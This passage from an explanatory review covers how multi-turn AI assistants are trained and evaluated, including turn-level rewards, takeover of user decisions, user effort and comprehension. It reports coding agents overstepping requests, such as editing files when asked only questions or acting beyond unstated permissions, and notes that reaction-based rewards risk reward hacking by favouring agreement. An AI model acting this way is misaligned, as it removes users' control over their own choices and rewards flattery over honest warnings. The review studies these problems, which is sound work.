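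The second model also learns from association, so if most successful conversations end with a polite summary, it can credit the summary for success that came from an earlier question. Wu and colleagues make this objection to methods that learn only from completed conversations. Their look-ahead avoids the problem by simulating what happens after different replies to the same message, but this requires many more simulations.

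Errors in the success check carry over too. If weak tests accept an incomplete program, the replies that produced it receive good turn scores.

### Scores from the user's reaction or the reference solution

The user's next message can also show how well a turn went. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses this signal in customer-service tasks, where the success check inspects the final state of a database. The preceding turn gets +1 if the user confirms something, ends the conversation or supplies information that the assistant asked for, −1 if the user asks for clarification, challenges a proposal or changes their mind, and 0 if the reply is vague. The simulated user labels its own reaction, and the assistant never sees the label. The training software compares the reactions at the same turn across a group of conversations and adds the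 result, at half weight, to the shared score. The reactions can differ even when every conversation in a group fails, so the assistant can still learn from that group.

Over nine sets of tasks, this raised the average success rate from 34.7 to 40.6 percent for a model with 8 billion adjustable numbers, and from 42.5 to 52.7 percent for one with 14 billion. Each figure averages three training runs, all of which showed an improvement. In a separate test with the smaller model, the gain disappeared when the reactions were assigned at random or attached to the wrong turn, so the content of the reactions mattered. But for the larger model, two sets of telecom tasks account for nearly all of the gain. Success on one of them rose from 26.3 to 83.6 percent. The other seven sets improved by less than half a point on average.

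The reaction rule also penalizes the assistant when it has done nothing wrong. If a user changes their mind after reading a correct draft, the turn scores −1. An assistant that warns a user about a real problem may lose credit because the user challenges the warning, while one that agrees with everything gets confirmations. Zhao and colleagues use the half weight as a cap to keep the final result dominant, which they say reduces but doesn't eliminate the risk of reward hacking.

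Zhou and colleagues instead use a second model, called a *critic*, that can see the reference solution, while the assistant can't see it and has to ask questions. They train the critic on pairs of recorded conversations so that the replies in the more successful one score higher overall, then use its scores to train the assistant turn by turn. This raised success rates by about 6 percentage points over other methods on their coding and web-design exercises. Access to the solution helps the critic identify which questions were worth asking, but may also lead it to reward a guess that happens to match the reference, which a critic without that access might treat as presumptuous.

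Some methods score only the clarifying questions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the assistant writes several candidate questions, a simulated user answers each one, and the score measures each question's information gain, meaning how much the answer changes the model's probabilities. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) also rewards individual turns by information gain. Unlike the final score, these scores can directly separate a useful question from a redundant one. But they depend on how reliable the model's probabilities are, and they don't show whether the assistant later used the answer.

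Any designer can copy two controls from these studies. One training run divides the final reward randomly among the turns, and another shuffles the turn scores. If either run produces an assistant as good as the one trained on the real turn scores, those scores add nothing useful and the shared score is the safer choice.

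## Checking whether the assistant takes over the task

The success check gives the same score whether the user or the assistant made the important decisions, and dividing that score among the turns doesn't change this. To find out whether an assistant takes over, a developer has to know which decisions the user would have kept for themselves, and then record who made them.

### What to count

Suppose the shop owner from the earlier example asks for a program that exports orders to a file. The assistant writes all the code, and five choices come up while it works.

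| Choice | What happened | Would the owner have wanted to make it? |
|---|---|---|
| Time zone of the dates | The owner stated it | Yes |
| What to do with an invalid date | The assistant asked, and the owner chose | Yes |
| Name of the exported file | The assistant changed it without asking | Yes |
| Order of the columns | The assistant chose | No |
| Which software library to use | The assistant chose | No |

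The owner cares about the file name because the warehouse's software looks for the old one. Call a choice *reserved* if the user would have wanted to make it. The takeover rate is then

$$T=\frac{n_{\text{alone}}}{n_{\text{reserved}}}$$

where $n_{\text{reserved}}$ is the number of reserved choices that came up and $n_{\text{alone}}$ is the number of those that the assistant made without consulting the user. Here $T$ is one third. If the assistant had mentioned the new name in its summary, the owner could have objected, so choices that the assistant announces deserve a separate count.

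The share of the text that the user wrote is easier to collect, but it can give a very different answer. The shop owner wrote none of the code but made two of the three choices that mattered. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents (assistants that edit files and run programs themselves), records whether the person or the agent wrote each piece of code. In most sessions the agent wrote either all of the code or none. Only about 60 percent of the agents' code ended up in the versions that users saved. Users presumably rejected some of the rest, and the agents may have replaced some of it.

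The number of questions an assistant asks is also easy to collect but can be misleading, because an assistant can ask what colour the column headings should be and then rename the file without mentioning it. The question rate is more informative if the developer computes it separately for requests that leave a reserved choice open and for requests that don't.

Unrequested changes are easiest to find in code, because software can list every file and function that differs from the original. Someone still has to mark which differences the request called for. The size of a change is a rough substitute for marking them by hand, but it can vary greatly for the same job, as it did for repairs in *UserSWE*.

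When writing the hidden goal for a training exercise, the designer decides which choices are reserved for the user. In real sessions, someone has to ask the user which choices those are. Users' corrections give only a partial record, since users won't complain about a change they haven't noticed, such as a new file name.

### Why a task-only reward might lead to takeover

An assistant with an incomplete request can either guess what the user wants or ask. Let $p$ be the chance that the finished work passes if it guesses, $q$ the chance if it asks first, and $c$ the cost of asking, in the same units as the reward. Asking pays only if

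$$q-p>c$$

The gain from asking depends on how well the assistant guesses unstated choices and how well it writes programs. Suppose the request leaves two choices open, the assistant guesses each correctly with probability $g$, and it writes a correct program with probability $s$ once it knows both. Then $p=sg^2$, $q=s$, and the gain is $s(1-g^2)$. The table shows these values for three invented assistants.

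| Assistant | Guesses a choice correctly ($g$) | Writes a correct program when informed ($s$) | Passes by guessing ($p$) | Passes by asking ($q$) | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Middling | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Strong | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.09 |

If asking lowers the reward by 0.1, only the middling assistant should ask. The weak one gains little from the answers because it usually fails anyway, and the strong one already knows roughly what people want. If the strong assistant improves until it guesses 99 percent of choices correctly, its gain from asking falls to 0.02. Better guessing therefore removes the incentive to involve the user, even though the user may care about the choices as much as before.

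The strong assistant in the table still gets at least one choice wrong for about one user in ten. These errors probably aren't randomly distributed across users. An assistant that learns the most common preference will keep making the same mistake with people who want something unusual.

The argument's weak point is the cost $c$. A task-only reward subtracts nothing for a question, so even a gain of 0.02 should favour asking. A question can still have an indirect cost, for example when it uses up one of a limited number of turns, or when a confusing answer from the simulated user leads the assistant astray.

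Many developers also add a small penalty for long conversations. As in the mathematics exercises, this penalty has a strong effect under GRPO when all four conversations on a task succeed, which happens more often as the assistant improves. An assistant that succeeds 60 percent of the time gets four successes in 13 percent of groups, while one that succeeds 95 percent of the time gets them in 81 percent. A penalty that hardly affects the weaker assistant can therefore decide most of the comparisons used to train the stronger one, always in favour of the conversation with fewer questions.

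When the success check doesn't cover a choice, such as a file name that no test checks, asking the user about it doesn't raise the reward, however capable the assistant is. If asking lowers the reward even slightly, the assistant has a reason not to ask.

The economists Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied the same problem for workers with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. Paying for the measured duties can draw effort away from the others, so a fixed wage is sometimes better. In their example, a teacher who earns a bonus for test scores neglects students' curiosity and creative thinking. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analysed a machine whose objective includes only some of the things a person values. They found conditions under which, when resources are limited, pursuing that objective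 indefinitely leaves the person arbitrarily badly off.

Both results depend on competition between what is rewarded and what isn't. In the earlier programming example, asking about the word-splitter involves the user and makes the program more likely to pass, so a task-only reward encourages the assistant to ask. Involving the user and passing the checks start to compete when the assistant can pass without the user's answer.

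*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related conclusion using a model with no training reward. A person, such as a doctor, has some information about an uncertain fact and receives a recommendation from an AI system. The person treats the recommendation as independent evidence, although it may rest on the same test results as their own information, and so counts some evidence twice. If the system keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, letting the system decide alone eventually becomes the most accurate arrangement. How soon this happens depends on how much the person's information overlaps with the system's. When the overlap is large, assisting the person is never best, and the most accurate arrangement switches directly from the person deciding unaided to the system deciding alone.

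The model covers questions whose correct answer exists in advance, such as whether a patient has a disease. But when the question is whether an export should skip an invalid order, the shop owner may have no preference until someone explains the options, and the owner's decision then makes one of them right. Training with a fixed hidden goal treats such a choice as a fact that a good enough assistant could guess.

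### What happened to questions in training

We can compare the predictions with the behavior of trained assistants. Zeng and colleagues recorded how often theirs asked a question instead of drafting or submitting. The table compares their full method, which includes the prediction training and a small effort penalty, with a version that uses the same instructions and loop but a task-only reward. It also shows what happened when they pushed each version to ask more.

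| Task | Version | Choices that were questions | Task score | Questions after the push | Score after the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Full method | 0.0% | 79.6 | 22.1% | 72.6 |
| Mathematics | Task-only reward | 0.0% | 77.2 | 36.8% | 73.0 |
| Coding | Full method | 2.9% | 51.1 | 20.6% | 48.9 |
| Coding | Task-only reward | 27.0% | 48.1 | 42.7% | 43.7 |
| Writing | Full method | 32.7% | 19.1 | 46.1% | 18.8 |
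| Writing | Task-only reward | 38.6% | 18.1 | 46.7% | 17.7 |

The differences between tasks fit the inequality. The mathematics problems left almost nothing to ask about. The coding request specified the function's name and inputs but left a few behaviours unspecified. The writing request left most of the document unspecified, and questions remained common there.

In the coding rows, more than a quarter of the assistant's choices were still questions under a task-only reward, which is evidence against the claim that such a reward eliminates them. Questions almost disappeared only in the version with both prediction training and the effort penalty. This makes sense, because learning to predict the user's replies improves the assistant's guesses, which raises $p$, and the penalty raises $c$. The published comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

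The assistant with the task-only reward also kept showing its work to the user, averaging 4.3 visible messages per coding conversation and 5.8 per writing conversation, where the limit was six. In the full method, the user still replied to drafts, which provided some check on the assistant's choices. But the user has to notice an unwanted choice before objecting to it, whereas a question from the assistant points it out.

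Zeng and colleagues conclude that a higher rate of questions does not by itself improve collaboration. Their test supports this but gives little evidence about well-chosen questions. They encouraged questions with a bonus for making the choice between asking, drafting and submitting less predictable, which rewarded variety whether or not the assistant needed information. The clearest loss was 7 points for the full method in mathematics, where questions were useless. In writing, the losses were about 0.3 points, smaller than the standard error of the scores.

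The instructions also tell the coding assistant not to ask about implementation choices it can reasonably make itself. If asked about a detail that isn't in the specification, the simulated user replies that it has no further requirement. The simulated users never object when the assistant makes a choice that the specification doesn't mention, so the experiment can't show whether real users would.

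Plain GRPO also gives mixed evidence. The instructions for the writing tasks told the assistant that it must ask questions, but even before training it delivered a complete draft in its first message in every conversation. Training neither caused nor changed this. GRPO can only strengthen behaviour that appears in some of the conversations it compares, so it can't teach an assistant to ask questions if the assistant never asks any.

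In coding, the average number of visible messages rose from 1.65 before training to 2.01 after, with almost no variation between conversations. Since those conversations ended with the first program, the message before it was probably a question. Training seems to have taught the assistant to ask once and then submit. This is the opposite of what the takeover argument predicts, although the user never got to comment on the program.

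Wu and colleagues used the question-answering test mentioned earlier, Abg-CoQA, to find out whether what *COLLABLLM* had learned about asking questions on coding tasks carried over to another kind of conversation without further training. The test consists of questions about a text, which people had labelled as either ambiguous or clear. The assistant was supposed to ask for clarification when a question was ambiguous and answer it when it was clear.

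| Assistant | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Answered when the question was clear | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.44% | 95.60% | 55.52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 16.26% | 90.40% | 53.33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with *COLLABLLM* training | 52.84% | 72.32% | 62.58% |

The average gives equal weight to ambiguous and clear questions, which may not match real use. From these figures, the trained assistant chooses the right action more often than the untrained one only if more than about a third of all questions are ambiguous, because it also asks for clarification on more of the clear ones. The test doesn't show whether the assistant's clarifying questions addressed the actual ambiguity. The engagement grade in the training reward may also account for some of the rise.

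Both trained assistants started from models with 8 billion parameters, and neither was close to solving its coding tasks reliably. They resemble the middling assistant in the invented table, which the argument predicts will keep asking questions. A fair test would also need an assistant that guesses well, and a designer could test both cases with a single model by varying the exercises. In half of them, nearly all simulated users would want invalid dates handled the same way, and in the other half they would split evenly. If the argument is right, training on the success check with a small turn penalty should reduce questions in the first half and preserve them in the second.

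### Assistants that do more than the request

Evidence about stronger assistants comes from tests of finished products. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested whether three recent coding models changed files when users only asked questions. They cut off 100 recorded coding sessions partway and had DeepSeek V4 Flash continue each one in the user's place for up to three exchanges. Each new message asked how or why, as in "how do we deploy this?", without requesting a change. DeepSeek V4 Flash also judged whether the assistant had created, edited or deleted any file while answering.

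Kimi K3 took over the task in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one session, the user asked why the program silently continued after an error. Kimi K3 agreed with the implied criticism and edited three files, and its edits included a change that nobody had mentioned. In another, the user asked how feasible something was, and DeepSeek V4 Pro replied that it had already built it.

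These counts depend on what qualifies as a change. A person checked ten of the judge's verdicts and disagreed with three, in each case because the assistant had edited only comments or documentation. Weighting these results to represent all 300 sessions suggests the person would have confirmed only about 55 percent of the cases the judge flagged, though ten sessions are too few for a reliable figure. Software could count file changes after a question without a judge, but the designer would still have to decide whether to include corrected comments.

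The users in these sessions may also have been unusually willing to delegate. Lim and Neo chose sessions in which the agent had written all the code, and there "why is this slow?" can be a polite request to speed it up. On a broader 1-to-10 scale of how far a continuation exceeded the user's request, about seven in ten continuations across all their tests received the lowest score.

In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of unrequested behaviour, coding agents made unintended changes inside functions in up to 59.33 percent of coding cases, altered surrounding code that should have stayed the same in up to 21.5 percent, and left behind unrequested test or draft scripts in up to 79 percent of runs on system tasks. Changes to a function's name or inputs stayed below 5 percent almost everywhere. Tests usually catch those changes because they call the function by its name, whereas an unrequested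 change inside a function can pass every test. Agents trained on test results would show this pattern, but so would agents that had little reason to rename anything.

Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, show how easily an evaluation can miss such behaviour. They gave coding agents harmless tasks in two versions that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the agent was allowed to do. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, never exceeded its permissions when the prompt stated them, but took unrequested actions in 17.1 percent of the same scenarios when it did not. Leaving out the permissions also raised the rate for every underlying model they compared, by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points. Takeover will therefore look rare in an evaluation whose simulated user always states what the assistant may do. The result also suggests that real users can prevent much of it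 by stating the limits.

These tests show that assistants take over tasks in products people use, and that success checks can miss it, but they don't show what causes it. Moonshot AI had reported excessive initiative in its model Kimi K3, and Lim and Neo relay a speculation that the habit comes from training on long tasks. This fits the argument about task-only rewards, but no comparison between training methods supports it yet.

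### How people share the work

An assistant that does most of the work may be doing what its users want. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations from the consumer version of Claude.ai in April and May 2026. A language model rated each one on a five-level scale, from the assistant acting alone to the person keeping complete control. The person led and the assistant helped in 72 percent of conversations, while the assistant worked alone or with minimal human input in 18.2 percent.

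How often the assistant does most or all of the work depends heavily on the task. It did so in 58.7 percent of conversations about making slide decks, 53.3 percent of those about converting documents, 42.9 percent of those about making spreadsheets and 4.9 percent of those about personal medical guidance. Shao and colleagues observe that people hand over work when the result is easy to specify and mistakes are easy to find. Still, the assistant did not do most of the work in about four in ten slide-deck conversations, so a rule of always taking over slide decks would fail many users.

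People also hand over whole jobs at once. In 41 percent of conversations, the request received the lowest rating for dividing the work into steps. But reworking the assistant's output was the most common response at every level of importance, peaking at 60 percent for tasks with consequences for other people. The share of output used unchanged fell from 21 percent for trivial tasks to 13 percent for those with the highest stakes.

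The study is limited evidence about coding assistants because it excludes Claude Code and Anthropic's other agent products. Its ratings are also uncertain. The researchers compared the model's labels with their own on ten conversations per category and found 56 percent agreement. They then rewrote the instructions until the labels matched completely on those same conversations, which doesn't show how well the final instructions work on others.

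In a controlled programming experiment, *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) had 20 students who regularly used GitHub Copilot work on similar problems with Copilot and with OpenHands, an agent that edits files and runs code on its own. Copilot suggests code and answers questions, but the person carries out the steps. The researchers chose problems that existing agents had not solved alone.

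These students clearly benefited from letting the assistant do more. They solved 60 percent of the problems with the agent, compared with 25 percent with Copilot. For correct solutions, the time they spent fell from 25.1 to 12.5 minutes, not counting the time the agent worked by itself. They also said that they could do things they couldn't have done before and that the work took less mental effort.

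The students also complained about the agent. One had not expected ten new files with more than a thousand lines each, another said the agent did not know when to stop, and a third had to ask whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file. On average, they preferred to keep using Copilot. Familiarity may partly explain this, since none had used a coding agent before. They had asked the agent to write the code, and they complained less about that than about the extra work it did and changes they couldn't follow.

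### When takeover is a fault

Many people use an assistant to avoid doing the work themselves, and a user who says "just make it run" has left the choices to the assistant as well as the coding. An assistant that then asks about the library, the column order and the file name is also ignoring the user's wishes. The amount of work the assistant does is therefore a poor test of whether it wrongly took over the task.

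The assistant is at fault when it makes a choice the user has reserved for themselves, either by saying so or by asking for an explanation instead of a change. It is also at fault when it makes a choice that affects other people or that the user can't easily discover or reverse. Renaming the export file is a small edit, but it could stop the warehouse from receiving orders. Choosing the order of the columns is harmless if the user can see it and ask for another. When the purpose is for the user to learn, even welcome help can be a fault, as when a tutor gives away the answer.

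Announcing a choice often solves the problem with less effort than asking. The assistant can write "I kept the old file name and skipped orders with invalid dates" and let the owner object. This works well for choices that are easy to change, but less well for choices that are hard to undo, such as deleting records. Since a task-only reward gives no credit for the announcement, the designer has to check for it separately.

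Measuring the fault requires exercises with both kinds of user, so a designer can write two versions of each job. In one, the user wants to decide how to handle invalid dates, and the tests check for that choice. In the other, the user is happy to leave it to the assistant, and the tests accept any reasonable handling. The designer then records how often the assistant decides for users who wanted the choice, and how often it asks users who didn't.

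An assistant that always asks will do perfectly on one measure and fail completely on the other, and so will one that never asks. To do well on both, the assistant has to recognize what each user wants, so the exercises have to contain clues. A user might write "I have to agree this with the warehouse" or "anything sensible is fine". Some clues should be less direct, such as a user asking why the program skips an order without asking for a change. If every exercise states the permission outright, the assistant may learn to look only for that statement, and it will get no practice with users who leave it out.

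## Checking what the result cost the user

When an assistant asks the shop owner how to handle invalid dates, the owner gets to decide but has to read the question, work out an answer and type it. Suppose one assistant asks only this question and then delivers a working program, while another sends four long drafts and the owner has to find a mistake in each of the first three. Both programs pass the tests, so a developer has to measure the conversation as well as the program to see the difference.

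### Adding up the cost of a session

Imai and colleagues estimate the cost of a session by counting its text:

$$C=\text{user tokens}+0.5\cdot\text{assistant tokens}$$

The user's tokens stand for the work of writing and the assistant's for the work of reading. Each assistant token counts half as much as a user token because people usually read faster than they write. Corrections and repeated explanations need no separate term, since they already add tokens to the total.

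They applied this measure to two sets of sessions with real people. The first comes from Collaborative Gym, a platform where a person and an assistant share a workspace and the assistant can search, edit documents and run code. It has 112 sessions of travel planning, 69 of analysing tables and 47 of writing a related-work section, which surveys earlier studies in a research paper. The main analysis keeps the 184 sessions that produced a finished artifact. The second set is the 42 sessions in which students made charts. Quality is the language-model judge's grade from 1 to 5.

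Travel plans with the top grade took from 854 to 60,324 tokens, a roughly 70-fold range. In the other tasks, too, sessions with the same grade often differed in token use by a factor of ten or more.

The users' effort probably differed less than these figures suggest. If nearly all the cost of the session with the highest cost came from the assistant, the assistant produced about 120,000 tokens. Reading that much would take around six hours, so the traveller must have skimmed or skipped most of it. Some trips are also harder to plan than others, but skimming and harder trips alone are unlikely to explain a difference this large.

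### Combining quality and cost

Imai and colleagues combine the two measures in a productivity index. For session $i$ it is

$$P_z(i)=z(Q_i)-z(C_i)$$

where $Q_i$ is the artifact's grade, $C_i$ is the session's cost, and $z$ converts each into the number of standard deviations above or below the average for that task. Suppose travel plans average a grade of 3.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and sessions average a cost of 12,000 with a standard deviation of 10,000. The table works out the index for two invented sessions.

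| Session | User tokens | Assistant tokens | Cost | Grade | $z(Q)$ | $z(C)$ | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 3,200 | 2,000 | 5 | +1.5 | −1.0 | +2.5 |
| B | 2,000 | 40,000 | 22,000 | 5 | +1.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 |

A and B have the same success score, but their index scores differ by two points. However, a session that uses 2,000 tokens and produces a grade-3 plan, with some meals left blank, also scores +0.5 on the index. A traveller who needs a complete plan would much rather have B. The index gives one standard deviation of quality the same weight as one of cost, and nothing in the data supports that choice. PARADISE instead derived its weights from users' satisfaction.

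How cost is counted matters less. Imai and colleagues recomputed the index using different weights for the assistant's tokens, only the user's tokens, or the number of turns. The session rankings correlated at 0.70 or above in every comparison.

All of these measures count text or turns, so they don't capture concentration, frustration or the work of checking whether an answer is right, as Imai and colleagues acknowledge. The question "Should a refund count in the month of the sale?" is ten words long, but the shop owner may have to call an accountant to answer it.

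### When a longer conversation is worth it

In Imai and colleagues' data, the relationship between the user's effort and the quality of the artifact depends on the task, which suggests that extra conversation is not always wasted.

| Task | Correlation between quality and cost |
|---|---|
| Writing a related-work section | +0.55 |
| Planning travel | +0.27 |
| Analysing tables | −0.13 |
| Making a chart | −0.48 |

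Longer conversations were associated with better related-work sections, perhaps because each exchange added papers or corrected the framing. In the chart task, the better sessions tended to be shorter. Students who quickly settled on a clear hypothesis did well, and long sessions may often have been long because something had gone wrong. These are correlations, so they don't show that an extra exchange improves a related-work section or spoils a chart. But applying the same penalty per message to every task would reduce rewards most on the tasks where longer sessions went with better work.

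Who does the extra work also matters. Imai and colleagues compared the quarter of sessions with the highest index to the quarter with the lowest, 59 sessions each. The assistant asked a probing question, one that clarifies or redirects the task, in 44 percent of its turns in the high group and 27 percent in the low group (their appendix gives 51 and 25 percent). They conclude that productive assistants clarify the task early and spare the user later repairs.

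This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the assistant asked 1.81 probing questions per session in both groups. The index subtracts user effort, so high-scoring sessions are short by construction, and the same number of questions gives a higher rate per turn. The users' behaviour is better evidence. Per turn, users in the low group corrected misunderstandings about twice as often (0.080 times, against 0.039) and asked more probing questions of their own (0.43, against 0.27). Session length alone doesn't produce these differences, but users with confused requests may have caused both the corrections and the extra effort.

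### Asking users what it cost them

Asking people whether the session was worth the effort would be simpler. Imai and colleagues tested six kinds of rating by correlating each one with the user's effort among sessions of similar quality. If users notice the effort and mind it, the correlation should be clearly negative.

The correlation between users' effort and their ratings was clearly negative only for Collaborative Gym users' overall satisfaction, and it was just −0.24. Their rating of the outcome hardly varied with effort (−0.04). In the chart task, students who put in more effort were more confident in their results (+0.41), although the extra effort did not lead to better grades. They may have trusted a result more because they had worked harder for it. Training an assistant on that confidence rating would reward it for long sessions.

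People can also misjudge how long their work takes. Imai and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues in which experienced software developers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20 percent faster. Ratings therefore need to be checked against conversation logs, even if token counts are a rough measure.

### Does training on success reduce effort by itself?

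A more capable assistant makes fewer mistakes, so users should have less to correct. In *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark that replays real coding sessions with a simulated user, stronger assistants generally succeeded more often and needed fewer corrections. A developer might therefore hope that training on success will also reduce users' effort.

*RealCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 101 command-line tasks with a scripted user who revealed requirements gradually, changed some of them and decided on risky actions. Of the runs that succeeded, 91.0 percent failed at least one check on how the assistant had worked with the user. This is a strict measure because a single failure counts. With six scenarios per task, an assistant that handled each one correctly two times in three would do about as badly. The models almost always followed a user's latest change (98.8 percent)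 but kept to earlier constraints only 54.4 percent of the time. A user who notices the lapse has to spend effort repeating the request.

Sun and colleagues trained the same model with and without rewards for the user's side of the conversation to see what those rewards do, which comparisons between finished assistants can't show. Their simulated user sorts each of the assistant's questions by how much effort it takes to answer. For example, the shop owner's full bug report might say that exported dates are a day early for orders placed in the evening, while the assistant has received only the words "the export is wrong".

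- "Which orders are affected?" is a low-effort question, because the full report contains the answer.
- "Did this also happen last year?" is a medium-effort question. The report doesn't cover it, so the owner thinks for a while and replies "I don't know".
- "Which function converts the time zone?" is a high-effort question, because the owner would have to inspect the code.

The assistant's most demanding question determines a session's rating. A session also counts as high-effort if the assistant answers a vague request wrongly without asking anything, since the user then has to find and correct the error. The effort score is the percentage of sessions rated low-effort, so a higher score is better.

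The training reward adds two terms to the task score. The effort term gives a bonus of 0.05 if every question is low-effort, and subtracts 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one. The preference term gives a bonus of 0.05 if the assistant follows the user's habits, such as answering only multiple-choice questions, and otherwise subtracts a penalty that depends on the habit. A session that earns 0.6 on the task and both bonuses gets a reward of 0.7, but a single high-effort question would reduce it to 0.15.

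The training software then limits the total to between 0 and 1, so a session with a perfect task score gains nothing from the bonuses, and one that fails completely loses nothing from the penalties. The two terms most affect sessions that partly succeed.

The task was to name the functions in a codebase that needed changing, starting from a vague request. The table shows the results for each combination of rewards over 488 problems.

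| Reward used in training | Task score | Effort score | Preferences followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 38.59 | 43.70 | 69.07 |
| Task only | 56.77 | 42.45 | 57.43 |
| Task and preferences | 53.35 | 37.75 | 94.21 |
| Task and effort | 55.48 | 87.15 | 47.25 |
| Task, effort and preferences | 56.26 | 75.55 | 89.26 |

Training on the task alone raised the task score by 18 points, but the assistant became no easier to work with and followed users' preferences less often. Sun and colleagues describe both effort and preference-following as deteriorating under this reward. The evidence is clear for preferences but weak for effort. The effort score fell by only about one point here and rose by two on the research questions of BrowseComp-Plus, where preference-following fell from 64.76 to 48.21.

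Adding both user terms lowered the task score by half a point and raised the effort score by 33 points and the preference score by 32. On BrowseComp-Plus, the full reward scored slightly higher on the task than the task-only reward, 26.63 against 25.45. In these exercises, considerate conversations could evidently reach the same task score as inconsiderate ones. The task-only reward did not favor the considerate ones, and small additional terms were enough to make the assistant prefer them. Low-effort questions also help with the task here, because the answers supply the details that the researchers had deleted from the request. The user terms might lower the task score more in a job where the most useful question takes the user an hour to answer.

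The effort and preference terms each improved only what they measured. The assistant trained on task and effort had the best effort score, but it followed preferences less often than the one trained on the task alone. With the preference term but no effort term, the effort score fell below its starting point and the task score dropped by three points. Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to the assistant asking many poor questions instead of the one it needs. In preliminary runs without bonuses or penalties for questions, the assistant asked 4.65 questions per session, and about half were good. With both bonuses and penalties, it asked 1.10, and 93 percent were good.

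The effort score should be read with caution for two reasons. First, after training with the full reward, the assistant asked a question on 100 percent of vague requests, up from 50 percent. The rule about wrong answers without a question never applies to an assistant that always asks, so part of the gain may reflect that rule. Second, the score depends on the model that plays the user and rates the questions. The same trained assistant scored 74.85 with GPT-4o in that role and 89.45 with GPT-5. The gain from training is about twice as large as this gap, but smaller differences between assistants would mean little. With real programmers, the trained assistant asked more high-effort and more low-effort questions than the untrained one.

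### How many replies a success takes

Zeng and colleagues measure effort more simply, by counting the user's replies after the opening request and the tokens in those replies. The table compares three versions of their assistant on coding and writing, including one trained with a small penalty for user effort. The last column applies Imai and colleagues' cost formula to the published averages, leaving out the opening request.

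| Task | Version | Task score | User replies | User tokens | Assistant tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Prediction training, with penalty | 51.1 | 2.57 | 69 | 460 | 300 |
| Coding | Prediction training, no penalty | 54.4 | 2.98 | 78 | 527 | 340 |
| Coding | Task-only reward | 48.1 | 3.29 | 82 | 550 | 360 |
| Writing | Prediction training, with penalty | 19.1 | 3.89 | 87 | 960 | 570 |
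| Writing | Prediction training, no penalty | 19.2 | 5.00 | 113 | 1,396 | 810 |
| Writing | Task-only reward | 18.1 | 4.79 | 105 | 1,168 | 690 |

On writing tasks, the two versions with prediction training scored almost the same, but the one without the penalty placed over 40 percent more burden on the user. It used all six of its turns in every conversation because nothing in its reward favoured stopping earlier.

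In coding, it is less clear that the penalty saved the user effort without making the work worse. The version with the penalty needed 14 percent fewer replies, but its programs passed 3.4 points fewer tests. That drop is about one standard error, so it could be chance. In mathematics, the penalty left the number of replies almost unchanged (2.24 with it and 2.23 without) but cut the text the user had to read from 871 tokens to 541. The score fell by 2.5 points, again not much more than one standard error.

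Zeng and colleagues average replies only over conversations that needed at least one, so conversations that end with the first message don't lower the average. This makes no difference in coding and writing, where the averages imply that every conversation continued. In mathematics, most conversations ended with the first message. Among those that continued, the full method needed fewer replies than the task-only version (2.24 against 2.42), but this advantage disappears when all mathematics conversations are counted (about 0.78 against about 0.73).

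A low token count can also leave out some of the user's effort. In the writing task, the assistant trained with plain GRPO produces a single draft, which takes about 180 tokens of user effort by Imai and colleagues' formula, a third of the figure for the full method. But the formula doesn't count any rewriting the user does after the log ends. Sun and colleagues' rule for wrong answers given without asking a question is a crude attempt to account for this work. With real users, a developer can measure it directly by recording how long people spend on the artifact after the conversation and how much of it they change.

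## Checking whether the user understands the result

A user who changes nothing after the conversation ends may have read the program and approved of it, or may never have opened it. The log and the test results look the same in both cases. To tell the difference, a developer has to question the user about the program or watch them work on it.

### Tests of understanding

Researchers who study how programmers read code have tests for each part of comprehension. Suppose a programmer has just built the shop's order export with an assistant.

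| Test | Example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Recall question | "Which of these four functions is in your program?" | Knowing what the program contains |
| Purpose question | "What is this function for?" | Explaining how it works |
| Change question | "What would the exported file look like without this line?" | Predicting how it behaves |
| Extension task | "Add a column for refunds, without the assistant." | Changing it unaided |

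Researchers also plant errors in a finished program and count how many the user finds.

An extension task comes closest to what users need later, but the score depends on the program as well as the person, since a tidy program is easier to extend. Recall questions don't have this problem, but a person can forget a function's name and still know exactly what it does. The questions also have to suit the user. The shop owner, who doesn't read code, has no use for function names but should know what happens to an order with an invalid date. None of these tests measures a general skill, because a programmer can understand this export and still be unable to write the next one alone.

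A raw score can mislead because people guess. If $s$ is the share of correct answers and $g$ is the share that guessing would produce, the usual correction is

$$\frac{s-g}{1-g}$$

A score of 59 percent on questions with two possible answers becomes 18 percent after correcting for guessing. It also helps to give the same questions to someone who has never seen the program, because an experienced programmer can sometimes work out the answers from the wording.

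### A game built with an agent or a chatbot

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, ran the most direct experiment on whether people understand programs they have just made with AI. They gave 54 computer science students at two American colleges up to 50 minutes to build a small web version of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board, in which players place two symbols per turn and win by filling a whole row or column.

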